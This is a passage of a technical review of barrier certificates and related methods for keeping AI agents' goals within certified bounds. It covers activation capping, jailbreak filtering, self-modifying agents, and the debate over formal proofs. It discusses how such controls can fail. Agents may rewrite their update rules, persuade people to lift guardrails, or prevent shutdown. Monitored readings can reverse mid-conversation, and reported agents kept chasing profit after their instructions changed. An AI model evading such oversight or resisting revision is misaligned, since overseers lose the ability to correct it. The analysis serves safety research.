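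The theorem is also only local, and hidden states can change a lot from one token to the next. Suppose the state is a single number h that is unsafe between −1 and 1, with B = 1 − h² and α = 0.1. If h moves from −1.1 to 0.5, it lands in the unsafe interval. At 0.5, B is 0.75 and its slope is −1, so the movement of 1.6 gives B a rate of −1.6. The inequality allows any rate up to −0.075, so the program makes no correction. The rate condition is satisfied because h is already moving toward the far edge of the interval, which lowers B.

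If the state is already unsafe, the theorem guarantees only gradual recovery. With α = 0.1, the bound on B shrinks by about 10 per cent per token, so it halves in seven tokens. With α = 0.01, halving takes 69 tokens, and many harmful answers can be shorter than that. The theorem therefore does not imply the low success rates of the standard attacks, which are an experimental finding.

### Barriers over a conversation

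Another approach tracks the state of a whole conversation from turn to turn. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2026) addresses attacks that gradually lead a model towards harmful content through messages that may each look innocent. Defences that check messages one at a time tend to miss such attacks.

Hu and colleagues treat a dialogue as a system with a state and train a neural network to act as a barrier function on that state. According to *TRACE* (2026), which uses the method for comparison, the state is a numerical summary of the conversation so far. If the barrier function predicts that the next turn would move the conversation into the unsafe region, it filters out that turn. Its training data came from four kinds of multi-turn attack on GPT-3.5-turbo.

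This is closer to a barrier certificate in that it accounts for how the state changes between turns. It also makes corrections differently, by blocking the input that would cause the change instead of editing the model's internal numbers. Blocking inputs suits a coordinate that depends mostly on messages, as the one on the Assistant Axis seems to, but it would not help if an agent's goals drifted because of its own notes or training.

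Hu and colleagues report stronger protection than other guardrails and a better balance between safety, helpfulness and avoiding needless refusals. They also describe the safety as invariant, but that claim depends on a learned description of how conversations develop, and attackers have an incentive to look for conversations that do not fit it.

### What each method confines

| Method | What it keeps within bounds | Form of B | How the state is assumed to change |
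|---|---|---|---|
| Capping on the Assistant Axis | A persona coordinate | Linear | No assumption needed |
| Capping against reward hacking | A coordinate linked to cheating | Linear | No assumption needed |
| *BarrierSteer* | Classifiers' scores for harmful content | Neural networks | Exactly as commanded |
| Barrier over a conversation | A summary of the dialogue | Neural network | As learned from recorded attacks |

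Capping has a polynomial B, but it does not establish whether the system's own motion could carry it across the boundary, as a certificate would. *BarrierSteer* has a rate condition, but its classifiers are not polynomials, the motion it assumes is not the model's own, and, like capping, it does not measure goals.

In the stock-market experiments, some agents kept pursuing profit after their instructions had changed. Such an agent could stay within the bounds on both its persona coordinate and its content score, because it can sound like an ordinary assistant, and an order to buy shares contains nothing that a classifier for harmful content would be trained to detect.

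## When the update rule is unknown or the agent rewrites it

A barrier certificate is a theorem about an update rule, f. If the agent follows a rule other than f, the theorem is still true but does not describe the agent. This can happen when the designer estimated f from limited data, or when the agent changed its rule after the designer finished the proof.

### Estimating the rule from data

A rule fitted to data never matches the agent's true update rule exactly, so a safety proof for the fitted rule may not hold for the agent. In *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, Lefringhausen, Hanna and colleagues (2025) look for a single barrier that works for hundreds of plausible rules. Their method also allows the state to be hidden, as an agent's goal weights would be, with only noisy measurements related to it available.

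The designer first chooses the form of the rule, a polynomial with some unknown coefficients, and a *prior*, a probability distribution over those coefficients before any data arrive. Bayesian inference then uses the measurements to turn the prior into a *posterior*, which gives more probability to coefficients that fit the data well. The posterior has no usable formula here, so a program draws samples from it by a kind of random walk. At each step, the program proposes slightly different coefficients and a different starting state, simulates the system, and calculates how probable the recorded measurements would be under that proposal. It tends to accept proposals that fit the data better, but sometimes accepts worse ones. In the long run, it visits each set of coefficients in proportion to its posterior probability. Neighbouring samples resemble each other, so the program discards 150 for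 each one it keeps.

Each retained sample is a complete polynomial update rule. A sum-of-squares search looks for a single barrier certificate B that meets the strict stepwise condition for every rule in a training set. The designer then fixes B and accepts it only if it works for every rule in a separate test set.

Lefringhausen and colleagues used 696 training rules and 232 test rules. By their theorem, if a barrier passes on all 232 test rules, we can be 99.9 per cent confident that it is valid for the true system with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Passing is strong evidence because, if more than 5 per cent of the plausible rules broke the barrier, the chance that 232 independent draws would all pass would be at most 0.95²³², or about 1 in 150,000. Their theorem gives a looser bound of 1 in 1,000.

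The test case was the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a two-variable model of a nerve cell that settles into a repeating cycle. At each step, x₁ changes by 0.1(x₁ − x₂ − x₁³) and x₂ changes by 0.1(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃). The program had to infer the three θs from 2,000 noisy readings of x₁ alone. The invariant region had to contain a disc of radius 1 and fit inside a disc of radius 3, and B could have degree up to six.

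The search found a barrier in all 50 runs, each with new data. Of these, 36 passed the test, and all 36 were valid for the true system. When the researchers sampled rules from the prior, without using the data, the search found no barrier in any of 50 runs.

A barrier that fails the test may still be valid. For example, suppose Model A's tipping point, θ, is unknown and the program samples 928 values of it. A barrier at b works for a rule if b is at most θ, so the highest barrier that works for all 696 training rules lies at the smallest θ among them. It passes unless one of the 232 test values is smaller. Each of the 928 values is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of passing is 696/928, or 75 per cent, however far the barrier lies below the true tipping point. The pass rate in the experiment was 72 per cent, but the similarity may be a coincidence, because that search had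 three unknowns and did not place the barrier as high as possible.

After a failure, the designer can draw new samples and try again, but each attempt gives a bad barrier another chance to pass. After ten attempts, the confidence could be as low as 99 per cent.

The 95 per cent also depends on the prior and on the chosen form of the rule. In the experiment, the form was correct, and the researchers supplied the strength of the noise and the whole equation for x₁. The true θs were all within 0.01 of zero, the centre of a prior with a standard deviation of about 0.32. For an agent's goals, nobody knows what degree of polynomial to choose or how measurements such as drift scores depend on the goal state. If the true rule contained a term that the chosen form left out, every sampled rule would be wrong, and passing the test would be weak evidence about the agent.

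### Neural networks as certificates

A neural network can replace the polynomial B when the update rule is not a polynomial or the barrier needs a complicated shape. In *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a barrier together with a controller and a Lyapunov-like function for systems such as pendulums and drones. Training penalizes any violation of the three conditions on B.

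Ideally, the penalty would depend on the worst violation in any state, but that is hard to find, so Jin and colleagues used averages over sampled states. An average can hide a violation. If B is −0.5, −0.5 and 0.4 at three starting states, its average is −0.2, so there is no penalty even though the third state breaks the condition. They acknowledge that a low penalty on the samples does not guarantee a valid barrier.

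A proof therefore needs a logic solver to check the whole region, as with polynomial certificates. If the solver finds a state that breaks a condition, training resumes with that state added to the data. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) cites FOSSIL, a program that combines neural networks with a solver in this way.

The same loop works when the barrier has a single unknown number, b. In Model A, let the starting set be x ≤ 0.3, the unsafe set x ≥ 0.6, and B = x − b. If training first produces b = 0.5, the solver returns x = 0.5 as a counterexample, because the weight is rising there at 0.025. If training next produces b = 0.45, the weight is still rising at the barrier, at about 0.012. At b = 0.35, the weight is falling at the barrier, and the solver can prove that no counterexample exists.

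If an exact solver finishes without finding a counterexample, the certificate is as good as a polynomial one. But the loop may never finish, because training can be unstable and the solver's task gets harder as the network and the number of variables grow.

### Language models that propose certificates

Candidate barrier certificates can come from any source, as long as a sound check follows. Taheri and colleagues asked language models to propose them. Their benchmark, BarrierBench, contains 100 systems with one to eight variables, and for 68 of them the language model must also design a controller.

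The model receives a description of the system and, if possible, the solution to a similar problem. It proposes a formula for B, which a program tests at 5,000 sampled states before passing it to a solver. If the solver finds a violation, the model receives the counterexample and tries again. The loop allows up to five rounds, each with up to four revisions.

| Model | Solved from a single prompt | Solved with the full loop |
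|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 17 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

Newer models have replaced both of these, so the scores may understate what is now possible. Within the loop, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 49 problems at its first attempt, 14 more after revisions in the first round, and 27 in later rounds. Taheri and colleagues credit the similar solved problems with speeding up the search. But the single prompt solved 41 problems without them, only eight fewer than the loop's first attempts. Chance could account for that difference, so the solver's feedback probably contributed more.

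One of the certificates is easy to check by hand. Four variables change at the rates 4.5 − x₁, x₁ − x₂ − 3, −0.5x₃ and −0.3x₄, and the model proposed

B = (x₁ − 4.5)² + (x₂ − 1.5)² + x₃² + x₄² − 25.

If p = x₁ − 4.5 and q = x₂ − 1.5, then

rate of B = −p² − q² − (p − q)² − x₃² − 0.6x₄²,

which is never positive. The barrier is a sphere around the system's resting point. Other problems are easier still, including one in which each step shrinks the state to a hundredth of its size, so a 90 per cent success rate does not mean that the method can handle difficult systems. The ten unsolved problems include systems that combine trigonometric and exponential terms, and the solvers often ran out of time on hard cases.

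A language model's mistakes do no harm if the check is sound. But in this framework, a language model also chooses the solver and may replace a function such as sine with a polynomial approximation, so the proof must account for the resulting error.

### When the tipping point moves

All these methods assume that the update rule stays the same after the designer finds a certificate. An agent that rewrites its own instructions or code may change the rule. Suppose a rewrite in Model A moves the tipping point from 0.4 to θ. The weight x on the unintended goal then changes at the rate x(1 − x)(x − θ).

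| Tipping point θ | Rate at x = 0.3 | Is x ≤ 0.3 invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.0315 | Yes |
| 0.40 | −0.0210 | Yes |
| 0.35 | −0.0105 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0 | Yes, but with no margin |
| 0.25 | +0.0105 | No |

If the agent's weight is 0.28 when θ drops to 0.25, the weight passes 0.3 after about 2.5 units of time. If the weight is 0.2, the same rewrite does no damage, because the weight is still below the tipping point and keeps falling.

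One remedy is a certificate that covers every rule the agent may adopt. If the designer permits any θ from 0.35 to 0.45, the worst rate at the boundary is −0.0105, so x ≤ 0.3 remains invariant. As with a bounded push, θ can move around within its range at any time. In fact, one identity covers a much wider range. With B = x − 0.3,

rate of B = x(1 − x)B − x(1 − x)(θ − 0.3).

The last term never raises B when θ is at least 0.3, so B meets the λ condition for all such rules at once.

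The drawback is that the worst permitted rule determines the region, even if the agent never adopts it. If the designer allows θ to fall to 0.2, no boundary above 0.2 is safe, and an agent that keeps θ at 0.4 has to obey the same limit.

The alternative is to find a new certificate before each change. For example, an agent with a weight of 0.1 could move to θ = 0.25 if it has a new boundary at 0.2. This allows more changes, but the current state must lie inside the new region, and every certificate must use the same unsafe set.

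Switching between update rules can make the state grow without bound, even if each rule is stable alone. Suppose rule P moves the state (x, y) to (0, 2x), and rule Q moves it to (2y, 0). Either rule alone brings every state to (0, 0) within two steps. If the agent alternates between them, the state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and keeps growing. A designer who required only that each new rule have a bounded invariant region containing the current state would approve every switch, because such a region always exists. If the unsafe set always contains every state more than 3 from the origin, the designer must refuse the switch to Q at (0, 2), because the next state would be (4, 0).

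Getting a new certificate also takes time. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that an agent acts without a certificate if it starts running its new version before the check is complete. The agent must therefore wait for the check, and a failed search may hold back a harmless improvement.

If each certificate is only probably valid, the risk that at least one is invalid also grows with each change. For example, if each has a 95 per cent chance of being valid, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are valid falls below half after 14 changes.

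### Whether an agent would keep its own goals

An agent would need less supervision if it chose only changes that preserved its goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an ideally rational agent would do this. Such an agent chooses the action that leads to the future it scores highest, and one available action is to replace its *utility function*, the rule it uses for scoring. Whether it preserves its goals depends on how it scores a future in which they have changed.

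Suppose a trading agent has the goal of cutting emissions and expects to score 60 out of 100 if it keeps that goal. It could adopt a new goal that awards 100 whatever happens, but it would then neglect emissions and score only 10 by its present goal. If the agent scores the future by the goal it will have at the time, it expects 100 and makes the change. If it uses its present goal and foresees how its behaviour would change, it expects 10 and refuses. An agent that uses its present goal but does not foresee the change in its behaviour may replace the goal by accident, because it expects no loss from doing so.

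Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of the changes and judges them by its current utility function. Their proof concerns an agent that reasons perfectly. It does not cover mistakes or changes caused by training or outside pressure, which the drift experiments with language models are most likely to involve.

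### Metagoals instead of guardrails

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that fixed guardrails will hold an AI system of human ability or beyond. He expects the system's adaptable parts to find ways around the fixed ones. The system might also persuade or bribe people, or other AI systems, to alter what it cannot alter itself. A guardian AI would help only if it had suitable motives. He presents these views as a strong feeling rather than a result, but his point about persuasion applies to any permitted range for θ, because someone has to enforce that range.

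He proposes giving the agent a *metagoal*, a goal about how its own goals may change. In the simplest version, the agent tries to make each change in its goals smaller than the previous one by a fixed factor:

size of next change < c × size of last change, where c is less than 1.

If the agent always succeeds and the first change has size D, all the changes together come to less than D + cD + c²D + …, which equals D/(1 − c). The same reasoning applies to the tipping point θ in Model A. If the first rewrite lowers θ from 0.4 by 0.02 and c is 0.7, θ can never fall below about 0.333, and x ≤ 0.3 stays invariant. Limiting each rewrite to 0.02 is not enough, because six rewrites could lower θ to 0.28.

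Goertzel uses the Contraction Mapping Theorem to aim for a stronger conclusion. If an update is a contraction, meaning that it always brings any two states closer by at least a fixed factor, every trajectory converges to the same fixed point. He applies a version of the theorem to probability distributions over the agent's possible states, and argues that the metagoal makes the update a contraction on average. He says he has only sketched the proofs.

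The argument has a gap at this step, because the metagoal compares one agent's goals at successive times, while the theorem compares two different starting states. Suppose two agents start with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 on the same goal, and each raises its weight by 0.01, then 0.005, and so on, halving the increase each time. Both obey the metagoal, but their weights approach 0.12 and 0.92, which are as far apart as the starting weights. Convergence to one fixed point might also be undesirable, because the agent's long-run goals would then not depend on the ones its designer gave it.

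Goertzel accepts that random events will keep the changes from shrinking to zero, and expects them to settle at a small, steady size. Small changes can still add up, because the metagoal compares the agent's goals with its recent goals, not its original ones. If each change moves a weight by 0.01 in a random direction, then after 400 changes the weight is typically about 0.2 from where it started.

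He lists seven ways the argument could fail in practice. For example, the agent may put too little effort into the metagoal, or rare shocks may outweigh it. A system with several stable states may not contract at all. Model A is such a system, since weights of 0.39 and 0.41 move apart. The agent's later modifications may also work around the metagoal, a weakness he also sees in guardrails.

In a variant called *moderated goal evolution*, the agent aims for a set amount of variation in its goals over each period. This leaves more room to adapt, but limiting how fast the goals change does not stop them from eventually crossing a boundary. Goertzel hopes to bias how an agent develops, but does not claim to offer a guarantee. He wants researchers to try metagoals in existing systems.

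### Measuring drift during self-improvement

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, monitor a model for drift while it improves its own work. Their *Goal Drift Index* combines changes in the output's meaning (weighted 0.38), statistical distribution (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). They used a small set of tasks to fit these weights to people's judgments of drift and to set an alarm threshold of 0.44.

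In the experiment, Qwen3-8B worked on 189 tasks, with up to 20 improvement cycles on each. A run stopped early if the index passed the threshold or if the model broke all its constraints in one cycle.

| Tasks | Quality before | Quality after | Mean drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

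The mean index stayed below the threshold even for the truthfulness tasks, where the violations included 91 fabrications and 48 overconfident claims. A low index is therefore weak evidence that a model still aims to be truthful.

The index measures changes in output, and a model can change its output a great deal while pursuing the same goal, such as when it corrects a faulty program. The index may also miss real changes. If each of its four components runs from 0 to 1, a complete change of meaning with nothing else altered would give 0.38, which is below the threshold.

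The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that reached a stable result within the 20 cycles, 27.5 per cent and 91.5 per cent. Even a perfect index would only show that the model had crossed the threshold, whereas a certificate proves in advance that it cannot.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no program can tell, for every agent and every rewrite, whether the agent would still be safe afterwards. He relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It shows that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

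The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program was safe, where a program that never produces an answer counts as unsafe. To find out whether some program M ever stops, we could write a new program that first runs M and then behaves like a program known to be safe. The new program is safe exactly when M stops. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

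Gumbau Mezquita applies this result to self-modification. He fixes a type of update and asks whether a program keeps its status, safe or unsafe, after the update. If the update depends only on the program's behaviour, so does the answer, and Rice's theorem applies whenever some programs keep their status and others lose it. This argument is sound. He then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program *already known to be safe* will remain safe, and that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing.

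Neither conclusion follows. In his own example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update removes its answers to every input except 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so a checker that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The only difficulty in the example is finding out whether the program was safe before the update.

For other updates, his claim about safe programs is true. Suppose a program answers k on input 0. The update replaces it with a program that, on any input y, runs program number k for y steps and answers only if program k has not stopped by then. The new program answers every input exactly when program k never stops. A program that always answers k is safe before the update, but predicting whether it stays safe would solve the halting problem. So no general procedure can predict this, even for agents known to start safe.

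A designer can manage without a complete decision procedure by using a check that never approves an unsafe change, even if it sometimes rejects a safe one. In Model A, where a rewrite can only change θ, the check for the boundary at 0.3 is whether θ is at least 0.3. More generally, exact algebra can decide whether a given polynomial B meets its conditions for a given polynomial rule. Deciding whether a system is safe at all is harder, and Taheri and colleagues note that it is undecidable even for some systems with very simple laws of motion.

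Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that his theorem may not apply if the agent can choose only from a small, fixed set of modifications, although he says this restriction reduces the agent's capacity for self-improvement. His claim that only unchanging systems can have lasting certificates is too strong, because one certificate permanently covers an agent whose θ keeps moving between 0.35 and 0.45.

The permitted changes can also be large. A cap on a program's output, like the caps on activations, holds no matter how the agent changes the rest of the program. This guarantee requires the cap to stay in place, and Goertzel doubts that it would with a very capable agent.

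Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a supervisor able to check a general agent must be just as general, and would need its own supervisor, which would need another, and so on. This argument applies to a supervisor that has to judge any agent without the agent's help. If the agent must supply a proof with every change, the checker can be small and fixed, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The BarrierBench loop divides finding and checking in a similar way. Gumbau Mezquita objects that such an agent could not make safe changes whose proofs were too complex for the checker. This restriction would make the agent less useful without making it less safe.

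Another of his theorems resembles Prajna's objection to simulation. A verifier that checks finitely many inputs, and approves any program that behaves well on them, will approve some program that misbehaves on every other input. This limit applies to test suites and alarms based on sampled output, but not to checking a barrier certificate, which uses the update rule itself.

Checking the rule is easy in Model A because a rewrite changes one number with a known meaning. A language-model agent rewrites itself by editing text or code, and nobody can reliably calculate how such an edit would change the update rule for its goals.

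## Whether the certified region is the right one

Suppose a designer has proved that the weight in Model A never exceeds 0.3, and suppose the update rule accurately describes the agent. The agent could still develop goals that nobody wants, because the weight may not measure the goal or the limit may be wrong. It could also do harm while pursuing goals that everyone approved.

### When the reading is slightly wrong

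A designer sees only a reading of the goal weight. If readings can be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction, a reading of 0.28 may mean a true weight of 0.33. To keep the true weight at or below 0.3, the designer has to hold the reading at or below 0.25. The corrector will then sometimes act on an agent whose true weight is only 0.2.

This margin adds to the others. In Model A, the corrector limited to 0.02 could not hold a boundary above 0.231, and it now has to apply its full correction starting at a reading of 0.181.

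Random errors may have no maximum. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, a true weight of 0.3 gives a reading of 0.25 or less about 16 per cent of the time. Averaging 25 independent readings reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, although the weight may change while the designer collects them. If the instrument always reads 0.05 too low, averaging does not remove that error.

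### When the reading stops tracking the goal

These calculations assume that the reading follows the goal at least roughly. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They recorded the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B as it processed true and false answers to yes-or-no questions, and found a direction that separated the two. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The reading reversed too, and false answers fell on the side where true answers had been. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

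The researchers suspected that the first direction tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day examples and fitted a new direction that the opposite-day trick no longer affected. Then they replayed two conversations, one about whether a language model is conscious and one in which a model talks about chakras and eventually calls itself a god. General science questions stayed on the correct side, but questions about the subject of the conversation switched sides. When the model played both parties in an argument about its own consciousness, the reading switched each time the model changed roles.

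Steering along a direction could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. If a direction for an unintended goal behaved this way, a corrector that lowered the reading along that direction might increase the goal's weight.

The experiment tested truth rather than goals, and it used few conversations. Stories that were plainly fiction changed the readings much less, and a smaller model with 4 billion parameters showed little change. It is encouraging that the readings for general questions stayed stable, but the readings switched for questions closely related to the conversation, and an agent's goals are usually closely related to its conversation too.

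Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a goal directly. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square on grids between 7 and 15 squares wide. They trained *probes*, small programs used to recover information from hidden states, to identify what each square contained. On grids 11 squares wide, a probe with a simple neural network identified about 76 per cent of squares correctly, while a linear probe identified only about 39 per cent. A barrier that is linear in the hidden state could therefore miss much of what the model represents.

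The better probe's best guess at the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. But its overall accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent once the model had finished reasoning and was about to act. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had by then shifted from the layout of the grid to its next move. A corrector would therefore get a less accurate reading just before the action it is meant to influence.

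A readable goal may also be hard to change. In preliminary tests, the researchers replaced hidden states with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing them at a single layer, at the tokens where the probes worked, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers edited every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the action. The single-layer result corresponds to q being close to zero in the formula for the smallest correction. q is not close to zero for every direction, since Meek and colleagues reduced cheating by capping one.

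The goal in this experiment was a place named in the prompt, and the probes estimated where the model took that place to be. They did not estimate how much weight the model gave to reaching it, which is the quantity x stands for in Model A.

Even an accurate direction may capture only part of the goal. Bounding one direction in a 4,096-dimensional hidden state leaves 4,095 dimensions unbounded. Suppose the true weight on an unintended goal is p + q, and the designer has capped p at 0.2 but doesn't know about q. If p stays at 0.2 while further training raises q from 0.05 to 0.15, the true weight rises from 0.25 to 0.35 but the measured value doesn't change. Capping 50 directions would still leave 4,046 dimensions unbounded, and the designer would need a reason to think that the goal doesn't depend on any of them.

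### Deciding which goal states are acceptable

Someone also has to choose the region. Limits on individual weights are easy to write down, but they can allow bad combinations. An agent that cares a great deal about finishing its task may be acceptable, and so may one that cares little about asking permission, but an agent with both traits is dangerous. With 20 goal weights, each either high or low, there are 1,048,576 combinations. A person checking one combination a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 2,200 working days.

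A designer who finds a bad combination later cannot simply cut it out of the region. Suppose the region is the invariant disc of radius 0.9 in Model B, and people later decide that x and y must not both be 0.5 or more. Removing that corner takes away only about 1.4 per cent of the disc, but the rest is not invariant. At x = 0.3, y = 0.8, for example, the state is outside the corner, but x is rising at 1.3, so the state soon enters it. The designer could instead use a disc of radius 0.7, which is invariant and does not touch the corner, but has 40 per cent less area. A region of another shape would probably lose less area, but would need a new proof.

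Some researchers think choosing the region is easier than it looks, because a specification does not have to describe everything people want. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of using proofs to make AI safe, recommends ruling out parts of the state space conservatively, for one use at a time. It also suggests using narrow AI systems to search for surprising consequences of a draft specification, so that people can correct it before relying on it. This would help with goal weights too, provided people can tell what a given combination of weights would lead an agent to do.

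The choice of region matters just as much when proof methods improve. In *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme, Ammann expects that as computers take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. She also treats the choice of acceptable risk as a problem of legitimacy, and wants research on how groups with different interests can deliberate about it. If an agent serves one company, that company may be the one to decide, but many agents also affect people who never agreed to use them.

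### Goals that ought to change

Goals that start in an invariant set stay there, whether or not the designer chose the set well. If the designer gave honesty too little weight and the region allows no more, the proof guarantees that the agent will never value honesty enough.

The argument for keeping an agent's goals stable is that unplanned changes don't tend to improve them. Qian argued that an agent can correct its beliefs by checking them against the world, but has no similar target for its goals. People also test an agent before they rely on it, and the results no longer apply if its goals change. Slow changes are especially troublesome because each one may be too small to notice.

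On the other hand, nobody yet knows how to write down goals with enough confidence to make them permanent. Circumstances and instructions also change. The agents that kept maximizing profit after Menon and colleagues told them to cut emissions failed because their goals were stable. Locking an agent's goals would be wise only if the designer trusted the first choice of goals more than any later process for revising it, which seems hard to justify for current agents.

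A wide region leaves as much room for drift as for legitimate change. Widening a region can also make it less resistant to pressure, as the discs in Model B showed.

A better compromise is to let the region move when an authorized person revises the goals. Suppose the update rule in Model B always acts relative to the current intended goal state, and the designer wants the agent to stay within 0.9 of that state. The squared distance V falls at a rate of at least 2V(1 − V), so an agent at distance 0.9 comes within 0.6 of the intended state in at most 1.02 units of time. If the designer then moves the intended state by up to 0.3, the agent is at most 0.9 from the new one, and the same argument applies. The designer can therefore revise the goals by up to 0.3 every 1.02 units of time, indefinitely, and the agent will stay within 0.9 of the current intended state.

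This works only if the agent accepts each revision, because the proof assumes that the pull towards the intended state moves with that state. It also gives great power to whoever can make revisions, since ten moves in the same direction would take the intended state a distance of 3 from where it began. The designer could require the intended state to stay within 1 of the original, which would keep the agent within 1.9 of the original, but any mistake in that outer limit would be permanent.

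Another option is to let the certificate expire. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. A wrong region would then stay in use only until the next review, provided the reviewers noticed the mistake and the agent did not prevent the shutdown.

### The same goals, different acts

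Even a well-chosen region limits only the agent's goals. Suppose an agent gives weight x to an unintended goal and 1 − x to the intended one, and chooses the act with the highest weighted score. An ordinary act scores 1 on the intended goal and 0 on the unintended one. A harmful act scores s on the unintended goal and 0 on the intended one. The agent chooses the harmful act if xs > 1 − x, that is, if s > (1 − x)/x.

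| Weight on the unintended goal | The agent chooses the harmful act if s exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 99 |

If s never exceeded 2 in testing, an agent with a weight of 0.3 would have behaved perfectly. It does harm the first time it meets an opportunity with s = 3, even though its goals have not changed. A lower limit on the weight makes this rarer, but no limit above zero prevents it unless something also limits s, which depends on the agent's surroundings.

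False beliefs can have the same effect. Arghal and colleagues compared the agent's moves with the map their probe recovered from its hidden states. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered map. The agent was apparently still trying to reach the goal square but had the layout wrong. The recovered maps contain errors, so the true share could be higher or lower.

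The agent could also be distracted. In mazes with a key that opened nothing, it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. Whether this is a second goal or a bad habit, a certificate for the weight on reaching the goal square would miss it.

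### The dispute over proofs for AI

A designer who wants to guarantee conduct must therefore describe the world as well as the agent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building safety on three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. In a barrier certificate for goals, the update rule takes the place of the world model, the unsafe set is the specification, and the program that checks the polynomial identities is the verifier.

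They argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. A system might also recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. They compare the problem to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

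*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, but adds that world models with formal guarantees remain hard to build. Critics focus on this difficulty. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof applies only to a system of symbols, not to the world itself. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults, but none of their proofs covered the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk.

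Biology is even harder. Some advocates of proofs hope to guarantee that a machine that makes DNA will never produce anything dangerous. Dickson points out that in 2022 one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to show all its effects.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing program, made a related objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that a world model and a specification only move the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather list the possible dangers and examine each one directly. He also thinks even a small language model has far too many weights for current verification tools.

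*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be true without being exact. A model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees supports a valid proof if the temperature does stay below 50. Similarly, one could prove that a virus cannot infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it through the surface of a human cell, without simulating a body. Because this test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

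To certify x ≤ 0.3 in Model A, the designer needs to know only that the tipping point θ is at least 0.3, not its exact value. No proof about the model can establish that bound. This reply therefore shows that a perfect simulation is unnecessary, but it doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because someone still has to find evidence for the bound. Physics and long experience provide that evidence for a power grid, but nobody has comparable evidence about how an agent's goals change.

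The defenders add a monitor as a second safeguard. It compares the running system with the model and hands control to a simpler backup if the two disagree. For instance, if θ is at least 0.35, a weight of 0.2 should fall at a rate of at least 0.024, so a rising weight at that point would show that the model is wrong. The main controller then needs checking only a short time ahead, as with the F-16's backup manoeuvre. For goals, though, the monitor would depend on the same readings whose reliability is in doubt.

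*Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes two further criticisms of Dalrymple and colleagues. It argues that a plan can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the agent's model of the world is of the wrong kind, and that verifying a fixed plan does not stop the agent from later settling into a stable pattern of bad behaviour as it interacts with its surroundings. The first criticism repeats the difficulty about evidence, except that the verifier's model need not be the agent's own. The second applies to any certificate that leaves out learning. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition already excludes such certificates, because it requires the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, but this does not make a complete model any easier to build.

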